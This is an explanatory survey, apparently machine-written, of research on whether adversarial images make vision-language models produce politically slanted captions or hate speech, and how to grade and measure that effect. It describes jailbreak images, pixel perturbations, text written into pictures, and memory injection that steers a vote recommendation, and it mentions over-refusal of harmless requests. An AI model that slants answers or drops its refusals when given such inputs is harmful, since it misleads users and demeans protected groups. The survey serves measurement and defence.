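# Whether Adversarial Images and Text Make Vision-Language Models Amplify Harmful Messages, from Political Bias to Hate Speech

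## Vision-language models, adversarial inputs and amplification

A vision-language model takes pictures and text as input and writes text; some also make pictures. People use these models to describe photographs, read charts and check whether a news picture is genuine. Developers train them to decline certain requests, including those for hate speech, which is speech that attacks or dehumanises people for a protected trait such as race, religion or sexual orientation. An adversarial input is a prompt that someone has chosen or altered to make a model behave in a way its developer or user does not want. The term comes from older work on image classifiers, where the worst result was usually a wrong label, but a model that writes text can go wrong in many more ways.

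Suppose someone photographs a crowd with placards outside a town hall and asks a model for a one-line caption. "Residents gather to oppose the new bypass" would be a fair answer. A caption that calls the same people a mob is politically slanted, meaning its wording favours one side without attacking a protected group. A caption that degrades some of the marchers for their religion is hate speech. How a picture can push the model towards slanted or hateful captions depends first on how the model takes in images.

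### How the model reads a picture

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. Images must also be converted into vectors before the model can use them. *From Pixels to Prompts* (Vo, 2026) describes the usual design. A vision encoder divides the image into small square patches, often 16 pixels on a side, and computes a vector for each. The encoder also combines information across patches, so the vector for a corner of a placard includes some information about the crowd around it. A smaller network, the projector, then converts these vectors into the format that the language model uses for words.

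Lee, O'Neill and colleagues (2026), in *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales*, built about as bare a version of this as one could ask for. They took GLM-5.2, a language model with 743 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and no ability to handle pictures, and joined it to an existing encoder of about 400 million. They froze both and trained only a projector of 50 million parameters between them. The language model then computes the probability of an answer *a* as

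$$p(a \mid x, q) = f\big([\,Z;\ \mathrm{emb}(q)\,]\big)$$

where *x* is the picture, *q* the question, *Z* the list of projected patches and emb(*q*) the word vectors of the question. The square brackets mean only that one list follows the other. On MMMU-Pro, a hard test of questions about pictures, the system scored 56.8% with the pictures and 42.3% without them. So a text-only model can make real use of pictures although nobody has changed any of its own parameters.

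The model processes the patch vectors as if they were words, even though they start out very different from text vectors. Lee and colleagues measured the angle between the average picture vector and the average text vector and found the two almost unrelated when they enter the model (a cosine of 0.02, where 1 means the same direction). The cosine rose to 0.91 only deep inside the network, by layer 77. A picture can therefore give the language model vectors that no typed sentence would produce. *Self-interpreting Adversarial Images* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) treats pictures as "soft prompts", which steer the model as an instruction would but don't have to correspond to any text.

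Some vision-language models feed the picture vectors into the language model through separate connections, called cross-attention, instead of placing them in line with the words. Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) describes a family of open models, most of which have an encoder. The 12-billion-parameter version has none and projects raw patches directly into the language model. Gemma 4 can use up to 1,120 tokens for one picture, while a request for a caption takes perhaps a dozen, so most of the input that determines the model's next word may come from the picture.

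### How the model learns to refuse

Early training teaches a language model to predict likely text, which in some contexts is hateful. Developers later train the model to refuse some requests, and Qi, Henderson and colleagues (2023), in *Visual Adversarial Examples Jailbreak Aligned Large Language Models*, describe the two techniques that were standard at the time. In instruction tuning, developers show the model requests paired with the answers they want, including polite refusals. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, they train a second model to imitate people's preferences between answers, then adjust the language model towards answers that the second model scores highly.

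Safety training with pictures follows the same pattern, except that each example contains a picture, a request, a preferred answer and a rejected one. Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *ContraSafe-VL*, assembled 53,101 of these. They also added 10,115 pairs in which the same request is safe with one picture and unsafe with another. For example, a request for help planning an event looks innocent until the attached picture shows a riot. Models also make the opposite mistake of refusing safe requests. One might refuse to write an article condemning domestic violence because the picture with it is distressing. A model that has only learned to be cautious about pictures in general would do badly in both cases.

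D'Incà, Sebe and Mancini (2026), in *Harnessing Textual Refusal Directions for Multimodal Safety*, point out that unsafe examples with pictures are harder to collect than unsafe text, and they tested how far refusal learned from text carries over to pictures and video. They used text alone to extract a "refusal direction", a pattern in the model's internal activity that goes with declining a request. Adding that pattern made models safer on pictures and video too, but without further correction it also made them more likely to refuse some harmless requests with pictures.

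A model may also refuse a request once and answer it on another try. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) sent 50 harmful requests to Llama 2-7B, a small model from 2023, in plain wording and without pictures. None succeeded in the ordinary run. When they repeated each request 100 times, Qwen3, a second language model acting as judge, found at least one harmful answer for half of the requests. An adversarial picture may therefore only need to make a rare answer common, rather than create a new behaviour.

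Refusal training also mostly doesn't cover political slant. The safety policies that Google DeepMind lists for Gemma 4 cover hate speech, harassment, sexual content and dangerous content, but not partisan wording. The twelve risk categories of Wu and colleagues include hate speech and harassment (2,580 of their 28,676 unsafe requests) and misinformation, but none covers political slant. This is reasonable, since plenty of people have legitimate reasons to want a partisan caption. But it means that models often won't refuse to write the caption about the mob in the first place.

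### Three routes from the picture to the answer

The simplest route is through what a person can see in the picture, such as a flag, a face, a meme or a slogan on a placard. If a placard in the town-hall photograph carries an insult to a religious group, a user can ask for a caption "in the spirit of the sign" without typing the insult.

A picture can also change the meaning of the text that accompanies it. "Tell readers what these people deserve" is a kind request beneath a photograph of volunteers at an award ceremony. The same request invites hostility beneath an ordinary news photograph of a religious minority marching. Jain, Arık and Thakur (2026) stress in their survey, *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models*, that such inputs can get past filters that check the text and the picture separately.

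The remaining route is to add a perturbation, a small calculated change to a picture's pixels that alters the model's answer but that people barely notice. In *Visual Memory Injection Attacks for Multi-Turn Conversations* (2026), for example, no colour value changes by more than 8 on a scale from 0 to 255. The attacker computes which way to change each value to make the desired answer more probable. This is much harder with text, because words are discrete and can't be changed by small amounts. Qi and colleagues compared the two for MiniGPT-4, an early open model in which a picture of 224 by 224 pixels takes up 32 tokens. There are about 10^362,507 such pictures, but only 10^128 strings of 32 words from a 10,000-word dictionary. Their search for an adversarial text needed roughly twelve times as much computation as their search for an adversarial picture.

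*Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) instead sorts threats by where in the model they arise: in a single type of input, in a mismatch between image and text vectors, or in the combination of inputs that look harmless separately. It puts a harmful request written legibly in an image in the same class as near-invisible noise, since both enter through the image alone. This grouping makes sense for an engineer looking for the fault, but it is less useful for judging what a human moderator could have caught, because a moderator can read the writing but can hardly see the noise.

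*A Blank Image Moves the Refusal Threshold of Vision-Language Models*, a 2026 paper, reports an effect that fits none of the routes, since a blank image has no content, no joint meaning with the request and no calculated pixels. The experiments covered 17 open-weight models and looked for harmful requests that a model refuses as text but answers once an image is attached, and for harmless requests that it answers as text but then refuses. Because the presence of an image can matter, a careful experiment compares an adversarial image with both a neutral image and no image.

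### Who wants the harmful output

In much of this research the user is the attacker and is jailbreaking the model, using a picture to make it write something it would otherwise refuse to, such as a hateful caption. Qi and colleagues found that a single altered picture could make several open models obey a wide range of harmful requests that they otherwise tended to refuse. It hardly matters whether the picture looks odd or the answer ignores what it shows, because the user is not being deceived.

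An attack can also target an innocent user. A stranger alters the town-hall photograph and posts it online, and a reader who doesn't want a slanted answer downloads it and asks the model what is going on. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues designed their pictures for this reader. The hidden instruction has to bias the answer, toward Republican or Democratic views for instance, but the answer must still fit the question and the picture or the reader will notice. That requirement probably limits how extreme the output can get, because abuse in reply to a polite question would reveal the attack in a way that a slanted summary would not. Attacks on innocent users are therefore likely to produce output closer to political slant than to hate speech, at least where the attacker wants the reader to keep trusting the model.

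An altered image can also take effect later in a conversation. In *Visual Memory Injection Attacks for Multi-Turn Conversations*, a user uploads an altered photograph of a landmark, asks where it is and gets a normal reply. When the user later asks which party to vote for, the model recommends the one the attacker chose, which was an invented party in the experiment.

Another type of attack changes what the model perceives but not how it behaves. In *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026) altered pictures so that commercial models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Grok 4.2, misidentified them. In hundreds of attempts to make a model mistake a person's identity or overlook sexual content, the attacks succeeded between 22% and 100% of the time, depending on the model and the task. Refusal training does not help here, because the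 model answers honestly about an image it has misidentified and detects nothing to refuse.

### What "amplify" can mean

Writers on the subject use "amplify" for at least three things, and evidence for one of them is not evidence for the others.

The narrowest sense of amplification is compliance, in which the model produces content with the adversarial input that it would refuse to produce if given the same request in its plain form. If a model declines to write a degrading caption but writes it once the user swaps in a different photograph, that is amplification in this sense, even though the caption is no worse than what the user asked for.

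Escalation means that the output is worse than the input. Suppose a user asks the model to polish the caption "Protesters block the road again" and gets back a line that calls the protesters parasites. The model has made the message nastier without being asked to. To show escalation, a researcher has to grade the input and the output on the same scale of severity, which takes more work than counting refusals. Qi and colleagues built their picture from 66 derogatory sentences, and it also made models more willing to give instructions for violence, which those sentences did not contain. This was not escalation, because the users in the experiment asked for those instructions in their text prompts.

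Reach means that more people see the message. The closest example comes from Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues and involves Grok, a model that answers questions publicly on the social network X. They took a headline saying that an unnamed billionaire had died and altered the image so that Grok identified it as a photograph of a particular businessman. When asked who it was, Grok gave his name. It never said he was dead, but anyone who read the headline and the reply together would conclude that he was. The reported success rates count answers, and measuring how many people would see or believe such a reply would require a different kind of study.

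Most experiments test whether models comply with harmful requests. Of the 65 attack studies that Jain and colleagues tabulate, 21 try to bypass safety training, the largest group. The rest try to cause errors, hijack models' instructions or corrupt their training data, and the survey has no category for escalation or reach. The standard measure, attack success rate, is the share of attacked requests that yield an answer which a judge (a person, a classifier or another language model) marks as a violation. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) calls it the principal metric for attacks on language models and considers it alongside the rate of unsafe answers to the unaltered requests, since some models give unsafe answers without an attack. Even with that correction, the measure counts violations without grading their severity. A caption with one contemptuous adjective and a caption that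 calls for violence count equally if the judge marks both, and a caption that is merely slanted usually doesn't count. A few newer benchmarks, such as *OmniSafeBench-MM* (2025), score severity separately from compliance.

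## Grading outputs from political slant to hate speech

To test whether a picture made an answer worse, evaluators first have to decide what counts as worse. If some of the marchers in the town-hall photograph wore the clothing of a religious minority, a model's caption could go wrong in at least seven ways, ranging roughly from mild to severe.

| Type of output | Definition | What the caption might do |
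|---|---|---|
| Slanted framing | Wording, emphasis or omission that favours one political side | Call the protesters a mob |
| Partisan advocacy | An open attempt to win support for a party, candidate or policy | Ask readers to vote for the councillors who back the bypass |
| Stereotype | A generalisation about a group, applied to its members | Assume that the marchers in religious dress dislike anything modern |
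| Insult | Abuse of a person or group, for any reason | Call the organiser a fool |
| Implied hate | Hostility to a protected group that readers have to infer | Remark that the town was nicer before certain people moved in |
| Open hate | An explicit attack on a protected group, or a denial of its members' humanity | State that followers of the marchers' religion are inferior to their neighbours |
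| Incitement | A call to harm a protected group or drive it out | Urge readers to go and attack the marchers |

The two ends of this list are clear enough, but the order in between is doubtful. Partisan advocacy is a normal part of democratic politics and often civil. A caption that openly asks for votes arguably does less damage than a slanted one that passes for news. Insults are also hard to place. Calling the organiser a fool is rude but doesn't target a protected trait, whereas the remark about how nice the town used to be is hostile to a whole group without using a rude word. The outputs therefore vary in at least two ways, how nasty the language is and what the message implies about people, and it isn't obvious that the two increase together.

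### Tone and content

*Beyond Hate* (Herrmann, Eder and colleagues, 2026) examines how distinct incivility and intolerance are in memes. It adds a label for each to 2,030 memes from Hateful Memes, a benchmark of about 10,000 captioned pictures originally labelled only as hateful or not. Incivility covers a rude, disrespectful or dismissive tone, while intolerance covers content that threatens pluralism, such as prejudice, calls for segregation, or stereotypes that dismiss a whole group. Two experts and a trained non-expert labelled every meme, and a majority vote decided the final labels.

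Half of the memes were civil and tolerant, 31% were uncivil and intolerant, 13% were uncivil but tolerant, and 6% were civil but intolerant. Those shares imply a correlation of about 0.6 between the two labels, so incivility is a fair clue to intolerance. But about one in six intolerant memes was civil, and judging by tone alone would miss them. The exact proportions may not hold on social media, because Hateful Memes is a deliberately curated set.

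The original "hateful" label mostly marked intolerance, matching it in 89% of cases and incivility in 80%. More than 90% of the memes that showed racism, religious intolerance or gender intolerance carried the label, but only 35% of the 63 politically intolerant memes did. Political intolerance here means denying that opponents' views are legitimate or calling for the elimination of political actors. The label was equally common in the whole sample, at 35%, so knowing that a meme was politically intolerant didn't help predict whether it was labeled hateful. This follows from the benchmark's definition, which covers protected traits but not party affiliation. A researcher who grades a model's answers by that definition could therefore miss a sharp rise in political hostility.

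Herrmann and colleagues also trained two small open vision-language models to apply the labels. When trained only on the hateful label, LLaVA-1.6-Mistral-7B missed 75% of hateful memes and Qwen2.5-VL-7B missed 58%, and they wrongly flagged 1% and 4% of harmless ones. After training on the two new labels, they missed 52% and 36% of intolerant memes and wrongly flagged 9% of tolerant ones. Part of the drop in misses may come from the models flagging more memes of every kind. OpenAI's GPT-5.1, which had no special training for the task, missed 16% of intolerant memes but wrongly flagged 21% of tolerant ones.

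Training on all three labels at once gives better evidence that they carry different information. Qwen then reached 82% accuracy on hatefulness, up from 77% when it trained on the hateful label alone. Training on only the hateful label also made it worse at spotting incivility (70%) than training on incivility directly (77%). The test set had 407 memes, so a gap of a few points could be due to chance, but a model would be unlikely to learn to judge tone from a label that mostly doesn't reflect it.

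### A scale for hate speech

Hate speech alone is better suited to a single scale. *Measuring a hate speech spectrum with faceted Rasch item response theory* (Kennedy, Bacon and colleagues, 2020) proposed one that runs from supportive speech (−2) through counterspeech (−1) and neutral speech (0) to bias (1), hostility (2), dehumanisation (3), violence (4) and support for genocide (5). The 11,143 annotators answered ten narrower questions, such as how insulting a comment was or whether it dehumanised a group, instead of picking a level themselves. The full set held 50,070 comments from YouTube, Twitter and Reddit.

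To turn the answers into one score they used a Rasch model. Such models are familiar from educational testing, where they separate how hard an exam question is from how able the student is. The version for hate speech also has a term for the person doing the rating:

$$\ln\frac{P(\text{label } k)}{P(\text{label } k-1)} = \theta_n - (\delta_i + \alpha_j + \tau_k)$$

The left side is the logarithm of the odds that rater *j*, answering question *i* about comment *n*, picks label *k* and not the next milder label, *k* − 1. On the right, θ is the hatefulness of the comment, which is what the researcher wants to know. δ is the difficulty of the question: it takes a much worse comment to get a "yes" on genocide than on disrespect. τ is the extra difficulty of the step from one label to the next. α is the rater's threshold, and a high value means that the rater is slow to call anything hateful. (The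 paper calls α "severity", which is confusing, because in ordinary speech a severe judge would be the one who convicts.)

To see the effect of the rater term α, suppose θ − δ − τ is 0.5 for a given comment and question. A rater who is quick to flag, with α = −1, has log-odds of 1.5, so the odds of choosing the more hateful label are about 4.5 to 1. A lenient rater, with α = 1, has log-odds of −0.5, or odds of about 0.6 to 1. The two raters will probably choose different labels for the same comment. The model accounts for this difference rather than treating it as error. It estimates each rater's threshold together with the comments' scores, so a comment that happens to reach four lenient raters isn't scored as milder for that reason.

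This only works if the raters overlap. If only one group of people had labelled the worst comments, the model couldn't separate the severity of the comments from the sensitivity of the raters. Kennedy and colleagues therefore gave each annotator 26 comments, six of them from a common reference set, and sent each of the other comments to about four annotators. The resulting scores had a reliability of 94%, which they consider enough to distinguish five or six levels of hatefulness.

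The rater correction uses one number per person, α, so it can adjust for someone who is lenient about everything but not for someone who is lenient only when the target is a particular religion.

A one-unit rise anywhere on the scale multiplies the same odds by the same amount, so distances are comparable in a way that those on a simple rating may not be. In Singh, Jaidka and Mukerjee (2025), *Labels or Input?*, for example, the language model GPT-4o-mini rated memes from 0 to 9 for hatefulness to produce training labels, and the step from 2 to 3 may not be as big as the step from 7 to 8. At test time, Singh and colleagues counted 0 to 4 as not hateful and 5 to 9 as hateful. This suited their purpose of sorting memes, but it would be a poor choice for studying amplification, because an answer that went from 5 to 9 would count as no change.

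However, Kennedy and colleagues' scale has no level for political slant, because all of its levels describe speech about identity groups. The caption that calls bypass protesters a mob would probably score near neutral, no matter how unfair it is to them.

### Measuring political slant

The quickest way to look for a political leaning is to give the model a questionnaire made for people. The best known, the Political Compass, asks respondents to agree or disagree with a series of statements and uses their answers to place them on an economic axis and a social one. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) objects that such multiple-choice tests cover only a narrow slice of everyday use and overlook bias in open-ended answers. The objection also applies to captions, since a model could give centrist answers to the whole questionnaire and still describe a crowd as a "mob".

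Forcing a model to choose also makes its political slant harder to grade. In October 2026 the design studio Convovo asked two models whom to vote for in nearly 500 US midterm races and told them to name one candidate without hedging. According to Bot Mutiny's *Grok, GPT Midterm Picks Split by Party, Study Finds* (2026), which relays a TechCrunch report, Grok 4.7 picked the Republican in 92% of its answers and GPT-6.1 Sol picked the Democrat in 97%. OpenAI replied that the test used a developer interface and doesn't reflect what people see in ChatGPT. The result shows a strong leaning when the models have to choose, but it gives little idea of how either would describe a photograph without being asked to pick a side.

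Paired prompts come closer to ordinary use. The tester sends two requests on the same topic from opposite political sides, such as requests for essays supporting each party's health policy, and compares the answers. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes a version with 1,350 pairs on 150 topics. A model judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, graded whether both answers were equally helpful and thorough, whether they acknowledged opposing views, and whether the model refused. On the first measure, even-handedness, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97%, Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, GPT-5 89% and Llama 4 66%.

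Grok 4 looked almost perfectly balanced on paired prompts, while a later version of Grok chose Republicans nine times out of ten. Even a single model could produce both results, because it can write equally good essays for both parties and still favour one when made to choose. KTRH's *AI Has An Opinion And It Usually Leans Left* (2026) reports that the Washington Post put contentious political questions to leading models and found that they consistently favoured left-leaning arguments.

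Scores on Anthropic's test have since risen close to 100%. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports 98.3% for Mythos 5.1 without a system prompt, against 94.9% for Mythos 5. Most of the gain came from requests for humorous political stories and for persuasion. In October 2026 the company reported 99% for three newer models. The Stochastic Parrot's *Anthropic's 99% Even-Handedness Score and a 36-Pair Mirror-Prompt Test Beside It* (2026), from a machine-run news site, could not find how many pairs or which grader lay behind that figure. In its own small test, which used a judge from outside Anthropic, two Claude models were even-handed on 34 to 36 of 36 pairs. That result is reassuring, but 36 pairs are too few to distinguish 99% from 95%.

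Paired prompts have a more basic weakness for studying amplification, because they only measure whether a model treats both sides alike. A model that wrote equally vicious captions about each party's supporters could get a perfect score for even-handedness. If an adversarial image made a model equally vicious to both sides, its score wouldn't change.

OpenAI's own method is more useful here because it grades each answer separately. The company wrote about 500 questions, five for each of 100 topics, with wording that ranged from charged liberal through neutral to charged conservative. GPT-5 thinking then graded the answers from 0 to 1 on five kinds of bias:

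- dismissing the user's viewpoint
- escalating it, by mirroring and amplifying the political stance in the prompt
- presenting political opinions as the model's own
- covering one side more fully than the other without being asked to
- refusing political questions without good reason

Escalation in this list means nearly the same thing as an output being worse than its input. It was also one of the three most common forms of bias OpenAI found, along with personal opinions and lopsided coverage. Neutral questions produced little bias and charged ones a moderate amount, with charged liberal questions having the largest effect. The GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower for bias than their predecessors, whose worst overall score was 0.138. Even the reference answers OpenAI wrote to illustrate objectivity scored above zero.

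Edwards (2025), in *OpenAI wants to stop ChatGPT from validating users’ political views*, criticised the gap between OpenAI's talk of objectivity and the contents of its paper. The criticism has some merit, because most of the five categories concern how the model behaves towards the user, and only lopsided coverage deals directly with the balance of the content. A caption that called the protesters a mob might pass on the other four. OpenAI also graded only text answers in ChatGPT, so its results can't show what effect adding an image would have.

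### What toxicity classifiers catch and miss

Many researchers have used Perspective, a free classifier from Google's subsidiary Jigsaw, instead of designing a rubric. It scores text from 0 to 1 for toxicity, which Jigsaw defines as rudeness or disrespect likely to make people leave a discussion. *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau et al., 2026) found 241 papers that use or study Perspective, including 61 that used it to evaluate language models.

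Perspective is best at detecting overt rudeness in English. Hartmann and colleagues cite earlier studies showing that it systematically misses implied hate, which takes background knowledge to recognize, and over-flags reclaimed slurs, African-American English and replies that argue against hate. In an early evaluation by its developer, Jigsaw, it rated the sentence "I am a gay man" as toxic. It gave one abusive Hindi word a score of 0.10 and the same insult in English 0.97. On tweets by members of the US Congress, its best F1 score for detecting political incivility was 0.33, where 1 would mean no misses and no false alarms.

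The remark about how nice the town used to be would therefore probably pass. "Tell readers what these people deserve" would probably pass too, whatever photograph appeared above it, because Perspective scores only the text.

A comment that scores 0.9 is one the classifier is more confident is toxic than a comment that scores 0.6, on the assumption that half of all comments are toxic. People also misread the higher score as meaning that the comment is worse. Kennedy and colleagues compared Jigsaw's scores with their own scale and found a correlation of 0.66 for toxicity, but only 0.42 for "identity attack", the category that sounds closest to hate speech. Their own classifier, trained on the ten questions, reached 0.84, though it had the advantage of learning from the same kind of data.

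Jigsaw also retrained Perspective without fixed version numbers. When researchers rescored RealToxicityPrompts, a standard set of prompts, with a later version, about 10,000 prompts went from toxic to non-toxic and 232 went from non-toxic to toxic. The new scores changed the ranking of 37 language models on a toxicity benchmark. If an attack from 2023 and one from 2026 have different Perspective scores, the difference may come from changes to Perspective rather than from the attacks.

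As of early December 2026, Perspective API still works, but its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives 31 December 2026 as the last day of service and offers no direct help with migration. Hartmann and colleagues have archived scores for 5.9 million snippets of text, which will help with old results but can't be used to grade new ones. The replacements also have problems. Detoxify, the most widely used open alternative, was trained on Jigsaw's data and uses its concept of toxicity. OpenAI's moderation service can change without a change of name, as Perspective did. Llama Guard and ShieldGemma are more flexible because researchers can supply a written policy, but studies that use different policies measure different things.

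### People and models as judges

Human judges often disagree, and their expertise affects how much. In Herrmann and colleagues' study, two experts gave the same intolerance label to 90% of memes and the same incivility label to 88%, but each agreed with a trained non-expert only 67% to 71% of the time. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.78 for intolerance and 0.77 for incivility between the two experts, and around 0.4 between each expert and the non-expert.

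Model judges agree with one another more often than human graders do. In Anthropic's test of even-handedness, Claude Sonnet 4.5 agreed with GPT-5 on 92% of pairs and with Claude Opus 4.1 on 94%, while human graders in a similar exercise agreed on 85%. But judges can agree because they make the same mistake. Their disagreements could come from how they define even-handedness. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports that the judges differed most on Llama 4, because GPT-5 sometimes accepted a pair as even-handed when one answer sounded helpful but didn't do what the user had asked.

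Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), in *Rating the Raters*, compared language models with people by placing the models on Kennedy and colleagues' human scale. Nine models, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, answered the same ten questions about comments from the same collection. A scale based only on the models' answers ranked the comments much as people had (a correlation of 0.92), but all nine models flagged hatefulness more readily than the median human rater. In a wider set of 33 models, the more capable ones tended to flag less readily.

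The pattern also varied by question. Relative to how readily they flagged comments in general, the models were quicker to apply the overall label "hate speech" and mostly slower to say that a comment dehumanised a group or supported violence or genocide. They seem to read the gravest questions more literally than people do. A model judge may therefore overstate how many answers are hateful and understate how bad the worst ones are. Checking whether models agree with each other wouldn't reveal this. For instance, they agreed well on the violence question, even though its five answer options didn't work as an ordered scale for them.

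Two other findings are relevant to experiments with pictures. Reversing the order of the questions cut the four least capable models' odds of choosing the more hateful label by between a quarter and almost a half. All nine models also flagged comments about Muslims more readily than expected, while most flagged comments about gay people less readily.

Much of this bias cancels out if the same judge grades the answers with and without the adversarial picture, using the same questions in the same order, because a judge that flags too readily will do so in both conditions. Bias that depends on the target group cancels less easily. If the picture causes the model to attack a different group, the score can rise or fall even though the hostility is the same. Human ratings of a sample of answers about each target group would help check for this. Sachdeva and Boudol tested judges only on comments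 written by people, mostly in English, so the size of these effects for captions written by models remains uncertain.

### One score or several

A model might first write a foul-mouthed caption about the organiser of the protest, then, given a different picture, politely explain that people of the marchers' religion don't belong in the town. The second answer would do better on a toxicity score but worse on Kennedy and colleagues' scale, and an average of the two might show no change. No choice of weights really solves this, because whoever chooses them must decide how much rudeness is as bad as a given amount of prejudice, and people reasonably disagree about that.

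Separate scores fit the evidence better. They would need to cover at least the direction and strength of political slant, incivility, and hostility to protected groups. Hostility to protected groups can be scored on a single scale that runs up to incitement, since Kennedy and colleagues' results suggest that the levels of hate speech fit reasonably well on one scale. Political hostility needs its own score, or it will go unrecorded, as it did in the Hateful Memes labels.

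A profile of four scores gives four chances for a score to rise by luck, so researchers should state in advance which score they expect a picture to change. The score for political slant will also be the least certain. Anthropic acknowledges that there is no agreed definition of political bias or agreed way to measure it, and a slant score means little without its rubric. A study of hate speech alone needs only one well-calibrated scale.

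## Testing whether a picture made the output worse

If a model receives the town-hall photograph and writes a caption that degrades some of the marchers, the caption alone doesn't prove that the photograph had any effect. The model might have written something just as bad with an unrelated picture or no picture. A researcher has to send the same request with the photograph and under both of these alternatives, grade all the answers in the same way, and measure the difference in scores.

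### The effect as a difference

Let *H* be the harmful response rate, the share of answers that a judge marks as harmful. The total effect of a test picture is *H*(test) − *H*(none), where "none" means the same request without a picture. This is the figure that matters to a company deciding whether to let users upload pictures. But it includes whatever happens when a user attaches any picture at all. To isolate the content of the test picture, the researcher also needs a neutral picture, one that is harmless and unrelated to the request. The total then splits in two:

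$$H(\text{test}) - H(\text{none}) = \big[H(\text{neutral}) - H(\text{none})\big] + \big[H(\text{test}) - H(\text{neutral})\big]$$

The first bracket is the effect of adding any picture, and the second is the effect of this picture's content.

A picture's effect can come mainly from its content or mainly from the presence of any picture at all. Chen, Dawoud and colleagues (2026), in *Which Image Property Carries the Jailbreak?*, sent 313 harmful requests to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. The attack success rate was 1.3% without a picture, 0.0% with an unrelated picture and 28.4% with a picture built for the attack. Adding just any picture wasn't enough, though some of the rise may be due to the wording that the attack puts around the request. In *A Blank Image Moves the Refusal Threshold of Vision-Language Models*, by contrast, one version of the open model LLaVA-1.5 refused 61.8% of harmful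 requests as text but only 29.3% when a plain white image came with them. A researcher who tested that model with a hateful meme and compared the result only with text might have blamed the meme for a drop that a blank image also produces.

The same subtractions work for severity. If *M* is the mean severity of the responses on an ordered scale, the total effect is *M*(test) − *M*(none) and the content effect is *M*(test) − *M*(neutral). The researcher has to decide how to score refusals. Scoring them as neutral keeps the same requests in every average. If they are left out, the average covers different requests in each condition. For example, if a picture leads the model to answer fifty requests that it used to refuse, and those answers are mildly nasty, the average severity could fall even though the model has produced more nasty content overall.

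Escalation needs a different subtraction, output severity minus input severity:

$$E = s(\text{output}) - s(\text{input})$$

The input here is the text and the picture together. Suppose a placard in the photograph carries an insult to a religious group and the model repeats it in the caption. *M*(test) − *M*(neutral) would be well above zero, because the model wouldn't have written the insult for a neutral picture. But *E* would be about zero, because the caption is no worse than the placard.

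### A worked example

In an invented example, a researcher sends a model 200 requests under each of the three conditions. The model gives 40 harmful answers without a picture, 70 with a neutral picture and 90 with the test picture, so *H* is 20%, 35% and 45%. The total rise is 25 percentage points, of which 15 come from adding any picture and 10 from the content of the test picture.

Could the 10 points be luck? Each request appears in both picture conditions, so the researcher can compare the answers in pairs. Say that 30 requests got a harmful answer only with the test picture and 10 only with the neutral one. The other 160 pairs didn't change. Score each request +1 if it changed for the worse, −1 if it changed for the better and 0 otherwise. The mean score is (30 − 10)/200 = 0.10, which is the content effect. The variance is the mean of the squared scores minus the square of the mean:

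$$\frac{30+10}{200} - 0.10^2 = 0.19, \qquad \text{standard error} = \sqrt{\frac{0.19}{200}} \approx 0.031$$

The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors to each side of the estimate, from about 4 to 16 points. If the researcher had used a different set of 200 requests for each condition, the interval would have been wider, roughly 0 to 20, which is a good reason to use pairs. McNemar's test similarly treats the 40 changed pairs as tosses of a fair coin, which would split 30 to 10 or more unevenly only about 0.2% of the time.

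The interval accounts for chance in the choice of requests but not for other sources of error, such as the judge and variation in the model's answers. Chen and colleagues found that judges typically disagreed by about 10 points on the success rate, and that switching to a judge from another company could change it by up to 18 points. Much of that difference should cancel out when the same judge grades every condition. A model may also answer the same request differently each time, so for their paired tests they averaged three answers per request. Even so, with 313 requests, the smallest effects they could reliably detect were about 6 to 10 points. They estimate that they would need 830 requests for an 80% chance of detecting a 6-point effect.

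### Choosing the neutral picture

A test picture's effect can be measured against a blank image, which has no content to dispute, or against an everyday photograph. For most of the models in *A Blank Image*, the choice made little difference. MiMo-VL-7B-RL was an exception. With its reasoning mode off, it refused 93.9% of harmful requests as text alone, 69.6% with a blank image, 87.5% with one particular photograph and 81.7% with a rotating set of twenty photographs. The measured effect of a test picture on its refusals could therefore differ by 18 points depending on which harmless picture was the control. A rotating set of photographs is a safer control than a single photograph.

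A picture also makes the prompt longer, and length alone can affect refusals. The same experiments therefore included a test with neutral filler text of equal length in place of the picture. In 11 of the 15 cases where the blank image had a clear effect, the filler didn't reproduce it. In the other four, the filler had about as much effect as the image or more, so those results may have little to do with vision.

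*MMJailBench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) includes the largest comparison of controls. Its attacks succeeded 34.8% of the time without a picture, 35.5% with a nature photograph or visual noise, and 37.0% with a blank image. With pictures relevant to the request, they succeeded between 43.2% and 47.7% of the time, most often with documents that appeared to authorise the request. In this comparison, most of the effect came from the picture's content, and the choice of neutral picture hardly mattered.

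An unrelated picture is still a crude comparison for some questions. A teapot differs from a crowd of marchers in many ways, so a worse caption for the crowd wouldn't show whether the cause was the marchers' religious dress, their placards or simply the presence of people. A closer control for dress would be the same photograph with only the clothing changed.

### When the model already complies

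If a model already complies with 98% of requests for partisan captions, a picture can raise its compliance by at most two percentage points. This ceiling problem is especially troublesome for political slant, because models often comply with partisan requests even without an adversarial picture.

Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *MM-SafetyBench*, provide a way to see how much it matters. They wrote 1,680 questions in 13 categories, including hate speech (163 questions) and political lobbying (153). For each question they made a generated picture of its key phrase, a picture of the phrase in writing, and a combination of the two. These are the attack success rates for the 7-billion-parameter version of LLaVA-1.5:

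| Condition | Hate speech | Political lobbying |
|---|---|---|
| Text only | 3.8% | 84.3% |
| Generated picture | 16.6% | 73.9% |
| Key phrase in writing | 39.9% | 94.8% |
| Generated picture and writing | 47.9% | 96.7% |

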